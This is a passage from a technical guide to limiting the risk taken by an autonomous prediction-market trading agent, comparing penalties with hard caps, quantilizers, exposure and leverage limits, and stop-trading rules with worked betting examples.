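The agent chooses π to make *L* as large as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses λ to make it as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds *d*, the opponent can make *L* arbitrarily low by raising λ, so the agent has to comply. At the solution, the multiplier λ measures how much reward the agent would gain if the owner relaxed the limit by one unit.

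In the running example, let the reward be the growth rate, the cost the fraction staked, and *d* 5%. The multiplier is the slope of the growth rate at a 5% stake:

λ = 0.55/1.05 − 0.45/0.95 = 0.050.

Raising the limit from 5% to 6% would add about 0.0005 to the growth rate per bet. If the owner instead dropped the limit and subtracted 0.050 times the stake from the growth rate, the best stake would again be exactly 5%.

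### When a penalty and a limit give the same policy

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state that, in general, a penalty can reproduce a limit when the problem is convex and the designer knows the correct multiplier. Convex here means that each further dollar staked adds no more to the objective, and no less to the cost, than the one before. The constrained solution is then among the best answers to the penalised problem, and it is the only one if the returns to staking strictly diminish, as they do for the growth rate.

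The correct multiplier depends on what the agent believes. If the agent in the running example starts to believe that its contracts pay with probability 0.65, the multiplier needed to hold its stake to 5% of the bankroll rises from 0.050 to 0.251. With the multiplier still at 0.050, it stakes 25%. If the true probability is still 0.55, its growth rate at that stake is −0.007, so it loses money over time on favourable bets. A hard limit would have kept the stake at 5%.

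If the agent maximises expected profit, a penalty on every dollar staked doesn't produce a moderate stake either. The agent stakes everything if the penalty is below its ten-cent edge and nothing if the penalty is above it, as with the score that subtracts CVaR from the return.

Some problems have no correct multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. The answer is *x* = π/6. If the designer instead minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, the answer is π/2 for any *c* below 1, which makes sin *x* twice the limit. For any *c* above 1, the answer is 0, which uses none of the allowance. No value of *c* gives π/6, because minimising a weighted sum skips any non-convex part of the trade-off curve. Neural networks seldom satisfy the convexity condition, so a reinforcement learning agent may have the same problem.

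Even when a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the multiplier adjust itself during training:

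λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*)).

The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when the model is within it, at a speed set by η. This method hit the 70% target for 15 of the 20 values of η that Ramirez and colleagues tried, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target while meeting it. They accept that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

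They also argue that it is easier to hold a developer to a limit than to a penalty. Anyone can check "no stake above 5%" against the trading record. A penalty coefficient of 0.050 doesn't guarantee any particular stake, and a developer who lowers it to 0.030 can describe the change as routine tuning. They advise using penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They admit that a model may meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data, so a trading agent trained under a 5% limit still needs something to block larger orders when it trades.

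### A limit on the average can fail in a single run

The constrained problem limits only *expected* cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still sometimes far exceed the limit. Suppose the owner requires an expected stake of at most 5% of the bankroll. An agent that stakes everything on one bet in 20, chosen at random, and nothing on the others meets this requirement exactly. Its expected profit on each bet is the same as if it always staked 5%, but it has a 90% chance of losing everything within 100 bets.

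Randomising can even be the best policy. Suppose the exchange accepts only $1,000 orders, the agent has one opportunity to bet, and its expected stake must be at most $500. The agent does best to toss a coin and buy only if it lands heads. Its expected profit is then $50, but half the time it stakes $1,000, twice the stated limit.

An owner can close this gap by counting each stake above 5% as one violation and requiring the expected number of violations to be zero. Because the count can't be negative, the chance of a violation must then be zero too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, describes a similar way to rule out forbidden states. It also describes a *safety filter*, a program that changes the agent's chosen action, if necessary, before it takes effect. With a 5% filter, an order for $3,000 becomes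 an order for $500. The agent can then maximise its objective without further restriction, because the filter is now part of its environment.

### A penalty of 20 cents

The difference between a penalty and a hard limit matters most when the agent is badly wrong. Suppose the owner of the $10,000 charges the agent 20 cents for every dollar it stakes above $500, and the agent maximises expected profit minus this penalty. A hard limit would instead block any stake above $500.

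| Believed edge | Expected gain on each dollar above $500, after the penalty | Stake with penalty | Stake with hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.10 | $500 | $500 |
| 19% | −$0.01 | $500 | $500 |
| 21% | +$0.01 | $10,000 | $500 |
| 220% | +$2.00 | $10,000 | $500 |

With its usual edge of 10%, the agent stops at $500 under either the penalty or the limit, so an owner who tested it only on such bets would find no difference between them. When the agent estimates its edge at more than 20%, it accepts the penalty and stakes everything. In the Burnley case it would expect to make $2.20 on each dollar, so a charge of 20 cents would do little to deter it.

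The large edges an agent believes it has found are also the ones most likely to be mistakes. Suppose that 1 of 1,000 contracts really offers an edge above 20%, and that the agent's forecasting program malfunctions on 20 others and reports an edge that large. The agent's expected profit then outweighs the penalty on 21 contracts, and the agent is wrong about 20 of them.

The penalty also fails for an agent that maximises growth, although that agent is more careful. If the owner subtracts 0.20 times any stake above 5% from the growth rate, the agent still stops at 5% in the running example, but on Burnley it stakes about 26% of its bankroll, compared with 31.5% without the penalty. If the bookmakers' odds were right, repeated bets of that kind would typically shrink the bankroll by about 12% per bet. A 5% limit would reduce the typical loss to 0.7%, though the bet would still be a bad one.

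A large enough penalty would work as a hard limit, because the agent could never calculate an edge high enough to outweigh it. The calculated edge is highest when the agent is certain of winning. For a 50-cent contract, that edge is 100%, so a penalty of more than $1 per dollar would always keep the stake at $500. The penalty would have to exceed $7 at Burnley's odds and $99 for a one-cent contract.

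The hard limit costs the owner most when the agent is right. If a 50-cent contract is certain to pay, perhaps because the event has already happened and the market hasn't noticed, the limit reduces the profit from $10,000 to $500. An owner who expects many such opportunities might accept a higher limit. For most owners, though, missing a windfall is less harmful than emptying the account by staking everything on a mistake.

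### What a single reward can express

Several mathematical results show that some goals can't be expressed as an ordinary *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, considers three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each of the three, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The paper also provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and, if it does, construct one.

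Bowling and colleagues discuss a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a situation that never arises. Two trading agents might behave identically in normal markets, but after a crash one sells everything and the other doubles its positions. If no crash occurs in training, both earn the same under every possible reward, so no reward can favour the safer one. A rule that blocks new purchases after a crash works whether or not the training data contain a crash.

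Szepesvári's post considers this question for constrained problems. An ordinary problem with one reward always has a best policy without randomness, but the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise, as with the $1,000 orders. No fixed price on the stake makes tossing a coin the only best choice. The agent always buys if the price is below ten cents per dollar, never buys if it is above ten cents, and is indifferent at ten cents. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with such constraints, but he shows that the usual learning methods can still be useful if the multipliers keep adjusting while the agent learns.

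Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. "Maximise profit, provided that the safety score is at least *c*" isn't a weighted sum, so no Markov reward ranks all policies as this instruction does, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the safety requirement.

In their other main result, Skalse and Abate prove that if one Markov reward adds up to an agent's total profit, no other Markov reward adds up to the logarithm of that total, or to any of the other standard risk-averse functions of it. A $1,000 loss matters more to a cautious owner who has $2,000 than to one who has $20,000, and a reward that depends only on the bet can't reflect this difference.

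Despite this result, the football simulation's daily rewards add up to the logarithm of the bankroll's total growth, because its formula uses the current bankroll, which already reflects past wins and losses. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every sequence of situations and actions, including impossible ones in which the bankroll doesn't match the bets. They acknowledge that the result can fail if only the possible sequences count. So a designer can reward logarithmic growth, as long as the agent's description of its situation includes the bankroll.

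The results also depend on what it means to express a task. If the task is only to make one fixed policy the best, some Markov reward will always do it. For example, the agent could earn one point whenever it stakes exactly 5%. But the designer would already have to know the right policy. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because learning rarely finds the best one, and a reward that ranks the rest badly may lead the agent to a dangerous policy.

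They also identify difficulty with instructions about what the agent *could* do. Their example is "always be able to return to the start", and the owner of a trading agent might similarly say "never hold anything you couldn't sell within a day". A designer who knows the market in detail can write a reward for this, but no single reward works in every market. Code can apply the rule directly by checking, before each purchase, how easily the contract would sell.

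### How limits distort behaviour

A hard limit can be badly chosen too, and an agent that maximises within it will then take its risks wherever the limit allows them. The best-known example in finance involves *value at risk*, which banks use to set limits on traders. It is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated probability, such as 5%. Unlike CVaR, it ignores how large the losses are beyond that point.

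Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a trader should invest to maximise expected utility when a hard limit caps the probability of ending with wealth below a chosen floor. In good outcomes, the trader behaves much as usual. In moderately bad ones, the trader buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst ones, the trader has no protection, because it costs most there and the limit doesn't require it.

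For example, suppose a trader with $10,000 and logarithmic utility can buy three contracts, which pay $1 if the market is good, bad or terrible and cost 48, 42 and 10 cents respectively. The value-at-risk limit requires a final balance of at least $9,500 with 95% probability.

| Market | Probability | Final balance, no limit | Value-at-risk limit | $9,500 floor in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
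| Good | 60% | $12,500 | $11,558 | $10,542 |
| Bad | 35% | $8,333 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Terrible | 5% | $5,000 | $4,623 | $9,500 |

The limit protects the trader in the bad market but increases the loss in the terrible one, because some of the money that pays for the extra protection comes from the outcome that the limit ignores. Basak and Shapiro find the same in their general model, where the trader loses more in the worst outcomes than a trader with no limit. They also find that traders under such limits can make the stock market more volatile when it is falling. Bourlès and Deroïan (2025) study financial institutions that own shares in one another and manage risk this way. As their links grow, the institutions take more risk and expose their creditors to larger losses.

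Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. This reduces losses in the worst outcomes. Under reasonable assumptions, expected losses can be several times larger with a value-at-risk limit. An autonomous agent would have the same incentive as their trader, even if it intended no harm. The strategy from the section on risk-adjusted scores, which gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 60% in the rest, satisfies a 95% value-at-risk limit on monthly losses every month. A limit on the most the agent could lose in any outcome would rule out this strategy.

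### What the objective leaves out

Penalties and limits both require the owner to know what to restrict. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent whose objective covers only some of the things a person values. Resources are limited, and each feature of the world contributes to the person's utility. They identify the conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising this incomplete objective makes the person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps taking resources from whatever the objective omits.

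Suppose the owner rewards profit and penalises drawdowns but forgets to mention that the money may be needed at short notice. If contracts that settle in a year are slightly cheaper than those that settle in a week, the agent will put the whole $10,000 into the slower ones. A larger drawdown penalty won't change this. A rule to keep $2,000 in cash would, but only an owner who has noticed the omission would write it. A cap on the total amount invested is useful because it also limits the harm from problems that nobody has thought of.

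Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person who sets an objective can do better if the objective takes the full state of the world into account, or if they can revise it over time. For a trading agent, revising the objective is more realistic, since no owner can list everything that matters.

Adding a term to the objective can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small reward for a useful intermediate step can lead an agent to abandon the final goal. Suppose a good trade earns $100 but ties up the agent's money for 100 days. To encourage the agent to keep cash ready for such trades, the designer adds a $5 bonus for each day it does so. An agent that trades whenever it can averages little more than $1 a day, whereas one that never trades earns $5 a day in bonuses, so the agent learns not to trade.

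### Quantilizers

Another approach is to make the agent optimise less. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for *quantilizers*. Taylor's motivating example is an agent whose objective is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from ordinary actions, such as those a careful person might take, and ranks them by how well they serve the objective. It then picks at random from the top share, say the best 10%, instead of always taking the best one.

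Suppose the collection contains 1,000 stakes from a careful trader's records. All but one are between 1% and 6% of the bankroll, and the other is a typing error that staked the whole bankroll. An agent that believes it has any edge will rank the largest stakes highest, so a maximiser always chooses the typing error. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 chooses it 1% of the time, ten times as often as the careful trader did. In general, picking at random from the top share *s* makes any action at most 1/*s* times as likely as it was in the original collection.

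A quantilizer choosing a stake for a single contract behaves the same way whether it estimates the edge at 10% or 220%, because the ranking of the stakes doesn't change. It is therefore unaffected by the error that makes the 20-cent penalty fail. But if it also chooses which contracts to buy, it will have overestimated the edges of many contracts at the top of its ranking.

The owner can adjust the share. *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes this as trading some capability for safety and calls the idea theoretical. Repeated betting makes the remaining risk serious. An agent with a 1% chance of staking everything on each bet has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 bets. A hard limit of 6% would remove the typing error from the collection, leaving the quantilizer to choose only among the careful trader's ordinary stakes.

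## Setting caps on stakes, exposure and possible loss

An owner who uses hard limits has to choose what each one measures and how high to set it. A cap can apply to a single bet, all bets that depend on one event, all open positions together, leverage, or the most the account could lose.

### The per-bet cap

A per-bet cap limits how much of the bankroll one bad order can lose, whether the order is a slip, like the accidental 98% bet that Grady and colleagues reported in the football simulation, or a confident mistake. On 20 March 2026 Raven-Agent, the prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting*, put the chance that US crude oil would settle at $100 or more by the end of the month at 18%, against the market's 65.4%. Its estimate was low partly because notes on the market's page mentioned oil only at "70+". A contract that paid if oil stayed below $100 cost 34.6 cents, so the full Kelly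 stake was 72.5% of the bankroll. The agent proposed a quarter of that, or $1,812 of a $10,000 bankroll. Ten days later oil settled at $102.88 (Ziady and Towfighi, 2026, *US oil settles above $100 for first time since 2022*). The proposed bet would have lost the full $1,812, and a 2% cap would have limited the loss to $200.

One way to choose a cap on each stake is to calculate how much of the bankroll would remain after a long losing streak. If the agent always stakes the maximum fraction *c* of its current bankroll and loses the full stake each time, it has (1 − *c*)ⁿ of its original bankroll after *n* straight losses.

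| Per-bet cap | Left of $10,000 after 20 straight losses | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6,676 | 67% |
| 5% | $3,585 | 36% |
| 10% | $1,216 | 12% |
| 15% | $388 | 4% |
| 20% | $115 | 1% |

Experiments often use numbers from the bottom of this table. Zhang and colleagues capped each market at 15%. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past prediction-market data, uses a prompt that advises against putting more than 20% in one position.

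The agent in the running example is very unlikely to lose 20 bets in a row if its probabilities are right. But an agent that buys 10-cent contracts with an 11% chance of paying has about a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 in a row, and an agent with a faulty forecasting program can lose every bet. An owner who wants to keep half the bankroll after 20 straight losses should cap each bet at 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or 3.4%, of the current bankroll.

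The cap on each stake should be a percentage of the current bankroll. A fixed cap of $500 is 5% of a starting bankroll of $10,000, but 25% once the bankroll has fallen to $2,000, and 20 straight losses of $500 would use up the full $10,000.

A cap on stakes is probably too high if a handful of bets account for most of the profit and loss. It may be too low if nearly every stake equals the cap, because the agent is then betting the same amount on weak and strong opportunities. Even a good cap doesn't prevent slow ruin if the agent keeps making losing bets.

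### Deriving the cap from a tolerance for loss

An owner can start from a tolerance for loss, such as "at most a 10% chance that the account ever falls below $7,000". Unlike a count of consecutive losses, this takes into account the wins in between. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximise the growth rate subject to a limit of this kind. They measure the fall from the starting bankroll, not from its highest past value.

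The exact chance of such a fall is hard to handle in general, so they replace the limit with a stricter condition that a computer can check easily. Let *R* be the factor by which one bet multiplies the bankroll, α the floor as a share of the starting bankroll, and β the accepted chance of ever falling below it. The condition is

E[*R*^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = log β / log α.

For a floor of 70% and a chance of 10%, λ is log 0.1 / log 0.7, or about 6.46. In the running example, a stake of *f* then has to satisfy

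0.55(1 + *f*)^(−6.46) + 0.45(1 − *f*)^(−6.46) ≤ 1.

The left side equals 1 when the stake is zero, falls below 1 for small stakes, and returns to 1 at *f* = 2.7%. The Kelly stake of 10% violates the condition, so the best allowed stake is 2.7%, or about $270.

The condition works because it limits the average of a score that rises as the bankroll shrinks. Each run's score is its bankroll, as a multiple of the start, raised to the power −λ. The score starts at 1 and reaches 0.7^(−6.46) at the floor of 70%, which is exactly 10 if λ isn't rounded. Each bet multiplies the score by *R*^(−λ), which averages at most 1, so the average score over many runs can't rise above 1. This remains true if each run stops the first time it falls below the floor. Fewer than a tenth of the runs can therefore fall below it, because otherwise their scores, all above 10, would raise the average above 1.

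The same argument covers every other floor, because the chance of ever falling below a share *x* of the start is less than *x*^λ. At a stake of 2.7%, the chance of losing half the bankroll is about 1% at most. The choice of floor is a matter of preference, as *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) notes, and it changes the answer considerably:

| Floor | Accepted chance of ever falling below it | λ | Largest stake |
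|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10% | 3.3 | 4.6% |
| $7,000 | 10% | 6.5 | 2.7% |
| $8,000 | 10% | 10.3 | 1.8% |
| $7,000 | 1% | 12.9 | 1.4% |

For a single win-or-lose bet, the method picks a fraction of the Kelly stake, here just over a quarter. When the agent spreads its money over several bets at once, the method can do better than fractional Kelly. Busseti and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 100 rounds with 19 risky bets available. Full Kelly grew at 0.062 per round, but 40% of runs fell below 70% of the starting money. With λ at 6.46, growth was 0.043 and 7.3% of runs fell below that floor, so the guaranteed limit of 10% was somewhat cautious. When they relaxed λ until the simulated risk was about 10%, growth was 0.047, against roughly 0.035 for fractional Kelly at the same risk. In a second test, with returns more like those of stocks, the two methods did equally well.

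Hsieh and Barmish limit the expected maximum drawdown instead. Their example is a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it otherwise. The stake that maximises growth is two thirds of the bankroll, but it has an expected maximum drawdown of 90%. Limiting that drawdown to 20% cuts the stake to about a tenth of the bankroll.

The guarantee from Busseti and colleagues assumes independent bets with the same known odds each time. If the contracts in the running example really pay with probability 0.52, an agent staking 2.7% has almost an even chance of falling below $7,000 at some point. An owner can allow for this by putting a pessimistic probability into the formula, and using 0.52 lowers the stake to 1.1%. If the agent may have no edge, no positive stake satisfies the condition.

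The agent also shouldn't recalculate the cap from its own probability for each bet. On the oil contract, with the agent's estimate of 82%, the formula would have allowed a stake of 22%, even more than quarter Kelly. The owner should calculate the cap once, from cautious assumptions about ordinary bets, and apply it to every bet.

### Bets that depend on the same event

Suppose each bet is capped at 5% of the bankroll, and the agent bets the maximum on ten different contracts that all pay only if the same candidate wins an election. Every order is within the cap, but together they put half the bankroll on one candidate.

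| Ten stakes of 5% | Ten independent events | One event |
|---|---|---|
| Total staked | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected profit | $500 | $500 |
| Chance of losing all $5,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 45% |
| Growth rate per round | +0.037 | −0.089 |

A per-event cap stops an agent from exceeding its per-bet cap by buying several contracts on the same event. Contracts that win and lose together amount to a single bet, so the two caps should be equal.

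Partly correlated bets fall in between. *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (2018) shows that a positive correlation between two stocks lowers their Kelly stakes. If *n* equal bets have a correlation of ρ between each pair, their combined risk is about the same as if the agent had spread the money over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent bets. With a correlation of only 0.3, ten bets spread the risk about as well as 2.7 independent ones.

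Deciding which contracts are related is harder. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) explains that an exchange may group several contracts under one event, such as a contract for each candidate, but that contracts it lists separately can also be related. Two contracts about the same person may differ in deadline, jurisdiction or the source that decides the result. The exchange's groupings are therefore only a starting point. Raven-Agent skipped contracts on oil reaching $105 and $110 because they were so closely tied to the $100 contract.

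A per-event cap can also block safe trades. Suppose a race has only two candidates, and their contracts cost 50 and 48 cents. Buying one of each for 98 cents guarantees a $1 payout, but a cap that adds up the stakes would treat the pair as a large bet on one event. Measuring the worst loss over all possible outcomes avoids this, but the owner then needs a reliable list of outcomes. If positions in supposedly separate groups keep losing money on the same news, the groups are too narrow.

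### Total exposure

Bets on separate events can still fail together because they all depend on the agent's own forecasts. The Gemini 3.1 Pro run that staked 38% of its bankroll on 13 football bets in one matchday averaged 2.9% per bet, so a 5% cap on each bet might not have stopped it. Raven-Agent's three recommendations on 20 March were bets against oil reaching $100, Bitcoin falling to $65,000 and Benjamin Netanyahu leaving office by the end of June. The agent chose all three on the theory that markets were overestimating dramatic outcomes, so all three were bad bets if that theory was wrong.

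An owner who runs several agents has the same problem. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents, running mainly on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, trade in simulated markets. All ten were right or wrong together far more often than if their errors had been independent. In the earlier of two fleets studied by Barton and colleagues, where every agent used the same model, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. Ten agents with $1,000 each and a 10% cap can therefore act like one agent with $10,000 staking 10% of it on a single idea. The owner should apply the exposure cap to all the accounts combined.

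When the agent pays for its contracts in full, the exposure cap is also the most it can lose if every open position fails at once. An owner who doesn't want a single disaster to take a new $10,000 account below $7,000 should set the cap at 30%, which leaves room for 11 positions of 2.7%. The cap also makes the agent miss opportunities, especially when contracts that take a long time to settle fill the allowance. If the agent stays at the cap for weeks and keeps rejecting better bets than the ones it holds, it needs either a higher cap or a rule that favours contracts with earlier settlement dates.

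The owner must also decide how to value a position. If an agent pays $270 for contracts at 50 cents each and the price rises to 90 cents, its position is worth $486. The agent can still lose all of it, but a cap on cost ignores the $216 gain.

Language models make mistakes when calculating stakes and exposure. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade with simulated money for 30 days in April and May 2026. Some, especially GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, repeatedly broke a limit on the share of the account in one asset, often because they wrongly combined the existing position, the new order and recent price changes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models in three runs staked about 0.2% more than they had because they added up their bets incorrectly. A separate program should therefore calculate what the total exposure would be after each order, including orders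 not yet filled.

### Leverage

A leverage cap keeps ordinary price moves from triggering a forced closure. In Barton and colleagues' later fleet, the exchange forcibly closed 205 of 6,400 positions (3.2%), but these accounted for 74% of gross losses.

The agents didn't reduce their leverage in volatile markets. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six bands by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours, and median leverage was five times in every band. The rate of forced closures was 0.7% in the calmest band and 4.3% in the most volatile. Most of the accounts used simulated money under lenient rules, and on a real exchange the closures would have come earlier. Agents stated how far the price was from forced closure in 45% of the turns in which they opened positions, but they chose the same sizes in those turns as in the others.

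Barton and colleagues recommend that code should scale leverage to volatility. At leverage *L*, a price move of about 1/*L* uses up the money behind the position. If the owner wants that point to be at least *k* standard deviations of a day's price move away, the cap is

*L* = 1 / (*k*σ),

where σ is the daily standard deviation. In the calmest band, σ was about 1.5%, if hourly moves are independent, and in the most volatile it was about 8.6%. Five-times leverage therefore put forced closure about 13 standard deviations away in the first case and only 2.3 in the second. With *k* = 4, the cap would be about 17 times in the calmest band and 2.9 times in the most volatile. Volatility can jump overnight, so an owner should add a fixed ceiling that applies even in calm markets.

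A ban on leverage doesn't reduce the growth of the agent in the running example, because even its full Kelly stake is only 10% of the bankroll. A leverage cap reduces growth only when the Kelly stake exceeds the whole bankroll, as it can for assets with small price swings. If forced closures cluster in the most volatile assets, the cap doesn't respond enough to volatility.

### The largest possible loss

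The contracts in the running example can lose only what they cost, but some trades can lose far more than the amount that first changes hands. Suppose an agent sells a put option on a stock with a *strike price* of $100 and receives $1 a share. The buyer may sell the stock to the agent at $100, whatever it is worth. Options usually cover 100 shares, so the agent receives $100. If the stock falls to zero, the agent must pay $10,000 for worthless shares and loses $9,900. A check on the amount of money changing hands would count this trade as 1% of a $10,000 account.

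The agent can limit the loss by also buying a put with a strike price of $95. If it sells the first put for $1.50 and buys the second for 50 cents, it again receives $100 overall.

| Stock price when the options expire | Sold put only | Sold put plus bought put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$1,900 | −$400 |
| $0 | −$9,900 | −$400 |

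If the shares fall below $95, the agent has to buy them at $100 but can use its own put to sell them at $95, as the Montréal Exchange explains in its guide to the strategy. It loses $5 a share and keeps the $1 it received. Fidelity's *Bull put spread* gives the general rule that the maximum loss is the difference between the strike prices minus the net amount received.

Capping the largest possible loss at 5% of the bankroll, or $500, allows the pair but blocks the put sold alone. It would also have blocked the trades of Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's imaginary put-selling fund. Selling a stock short has no maximum loss, because the price can rise without limit, so the agent could do it only if it also held an option that caps the loss.

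The check has to cover the whole account as it would stand after the order. If the agent holds both puts and then sells the $95 one for 20 cents a share, it removes the protection and raises the possible loss from $400 to $9,880. A check of the order alone could miss this, because the order brings in $20.

Protection costs money. The put that the agent bought used up a third of the $150 it received for the put it sold, and in most months the bought put would expire worthless. A cap that is too loose is hard to spot from the trading record, since a strategy with rare large losses can look safe for years. The owner should check the account's calculated worst case every day instead of waiting for a loss to show that the cap is too loose.

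### What a cap costs when the agent is right

One objection to all these caps is that they waste good opportunities. In the running example, if the agent's probability is correct, a 2.7% cap cuts the growth rate by more than half, from 0.0050 to 0.0023. The table compares an agent that stakes the full 10% with one capped at 2.7%, assuming that each wins the expected number of bets out of 100.

| True probability | Bankroll at 10% | Bankroll at 2.7% | Effect of the cap |
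|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (agent is right) | $16,501 | $12,632 | −$3,869 |
| 0.52 | $9,038 | $10,742 | +$1,704 |
| 0.50 | $6,050 | $9,642 | +$3,592 |
| 0.45 | $2,218 | $7,360 | +$5,142 |

If the true probability is either 0.55 or 0.50, the cap raises the average growth rate whenever the chance that it is 0.50 is above about 36%. An owner who thinks that chance is lower gives up growth to reduce the risk of falling below $7,000.

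The objection is stronger for bets that look exceptional. On the oil contract, a quarter Kelly stake of $1,812 would have made about $3,400 if the agent had been right, while a stake capped at 2.7% would have made $510. The cap would have saved about $1,540 when the bet lost, but would have cost almost $2,900 in profit if the bet had won. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees strongly with the market.

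*Beyond Forecasting* compares ways of sizing stakes using Raven-Agent's past decisions. Staking $10 on each of 58 bets lost 10.7% of the money staked. Dividing the same $580 in proportion to the agent's believed advantage lost 55.5%, so the bets that looked best to the agent did worse than the others. But after Raven-Agent's own filters had removed 16 of the 58, quarter Kelly stakes on the rest returned 15.9%, whereas equal stakes lost 4.7%. Staking more where the believed advantage is larger can therefore pay, provided that the worst forecasts have already been filtered out. The sample is small and comes from one agent.

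An owner can collect the same evidence by recording the stake the agent proposed before the cap reduced it. If the reduced bets would have been profitable at full size over several hundred trades, the owner has a case for raising the cap.

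## Setting the rules for when to stop trading

Caps limit what an agent can lose on its open bets, but an agent that keeps making bad bets within its caps will still drain the account. A *stop-trading rule* ends or suspends trading under a stated condition. The owner has to decide what triggers each rule, what happens to open positions, and who may restart trading. The table gives a reasonable version of each of the five common rules for a $10,000 account.

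| Rule | Trigger | Open positions | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position stop-loss | One position falls to a set price | Sell that position only | The agent, after a new forecast |
| Daily loss limit | The account loses a set share within 24 hours | Keep contracts paid in full; close leveraged positions | Automatic, after a fixed wait |
| Drawdown halt | The bankroll falls to a set level | Same as above | The owner, after a review |
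| Edge halt | The agent's forecasts do worse than market prices over a long record | Hold or sell, as the owner decides | The owner, after a successful trial on paper |
| Manual kill switch | A person thinks something is wrong | Cancel all orders, then decide | The owner, after finding the cause |

Every rule except the position stop-loss should also cancel unfilled orders, which could otherwise open new positions after the halt. The agent must still be able to reduce its risk, because a leveraged position can keep losing money while the agent is frozen. Selling a contract that is paid in full may achieve little, since it can lose no more than its cost. The kill switch covers failures that no numerical trigger would catch, and it has to work quickly. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty trading software.

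### A halt at $8,000

Suppose the owner halts the agent in the running example if its bankroll ever falls to $8,000, 20% below the start. The owner can calculate the chance of this with Thorp's formula for the probability that a bankroll ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Stake | True probability 0.55 | True probability 0.52 | True probability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (full Kelly at 0.55) | 80% | certain | certain |
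| 5% (half) | 51% | 87% | certain |
| 2.5% (quarter) | 21% | 61% | certain |

Busseti and colleagues prove a bound that gives nearly the same figures for the 0.55 column, as upper limits. At full Kelly, the halt will probably shut down an agent even if its forecasts are good.

If the agent makes large bets, a halt is also only weak evidence that it has no edge. Suppose the owner initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have its believed edge or none. If the agent bets full Kelly and falls to $8,000, the chance that it has no edge rises only from 50% to about 56%. At quarter Kelly, the chance rises to about 83%, because an agent with the believed edge seldom loses that much.

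The owner therefore has to choose the halt level and the stake together. Keeping the chance of halting a sound agent at 10% requires a stake of about 1.8% of the bankroll. An owner who wants larger stakes has to either set a lower halt level or accept a higher chance of halting a sound agent.

Smaller stakes also delay the halt when the agent is bad. An agent with no edge takes about 50 bets on average to fall to $8,000 if it stakes 10% on each bet, and about 750 if it stakes 2.5%. At one trade a day, the agent staking 2.5% would lose money for about two years before halting.

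### Measuring from the start or from the peak

Many owners would rather measure the fall from the highest balance so far, which also protects profits. If the bankroll rises to $15,000, a 20% limit stops trading at $12,000 instead of $8,000. But an agent that keeps betting a fixed share of its bankroll will eventually hit any such limit, however good its forecasts are. At quarter Kelly, nine straight losses are enough for a 20% drawdown. The chance of losing any particular nine bets in a row is about 1 in 1,300, so a long enough series of bets will include such a streak.

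| Stake, with correct probabilities | Chance of ever falling 20% below the start | Average number of bets before a 20% fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | about 13 |
| 5% | 51% | about 43 |
| 2.5% | 21% | about 185 |

*On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (2014) gives a general result for a quantity that drifts upwards while fluctuating at random, as the logarithm of a growing bankroll roughly does. The average rise to the peak before the first fall of size *a* is

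(e^(γ*a*) − 1) / γ,

where γ is twice the drift divided by the variance. This is finite for every *a*, so the fall always comes, but it grows exponentially. Tolerating a slightly larger drawdown can therefore postpone the halt for a long time.

A halt triggered by a fall from peak value is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent has failed. The owner should treat it as a planned inspection and decide beforehand what to check.

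### Shrinking the stakes near a floor

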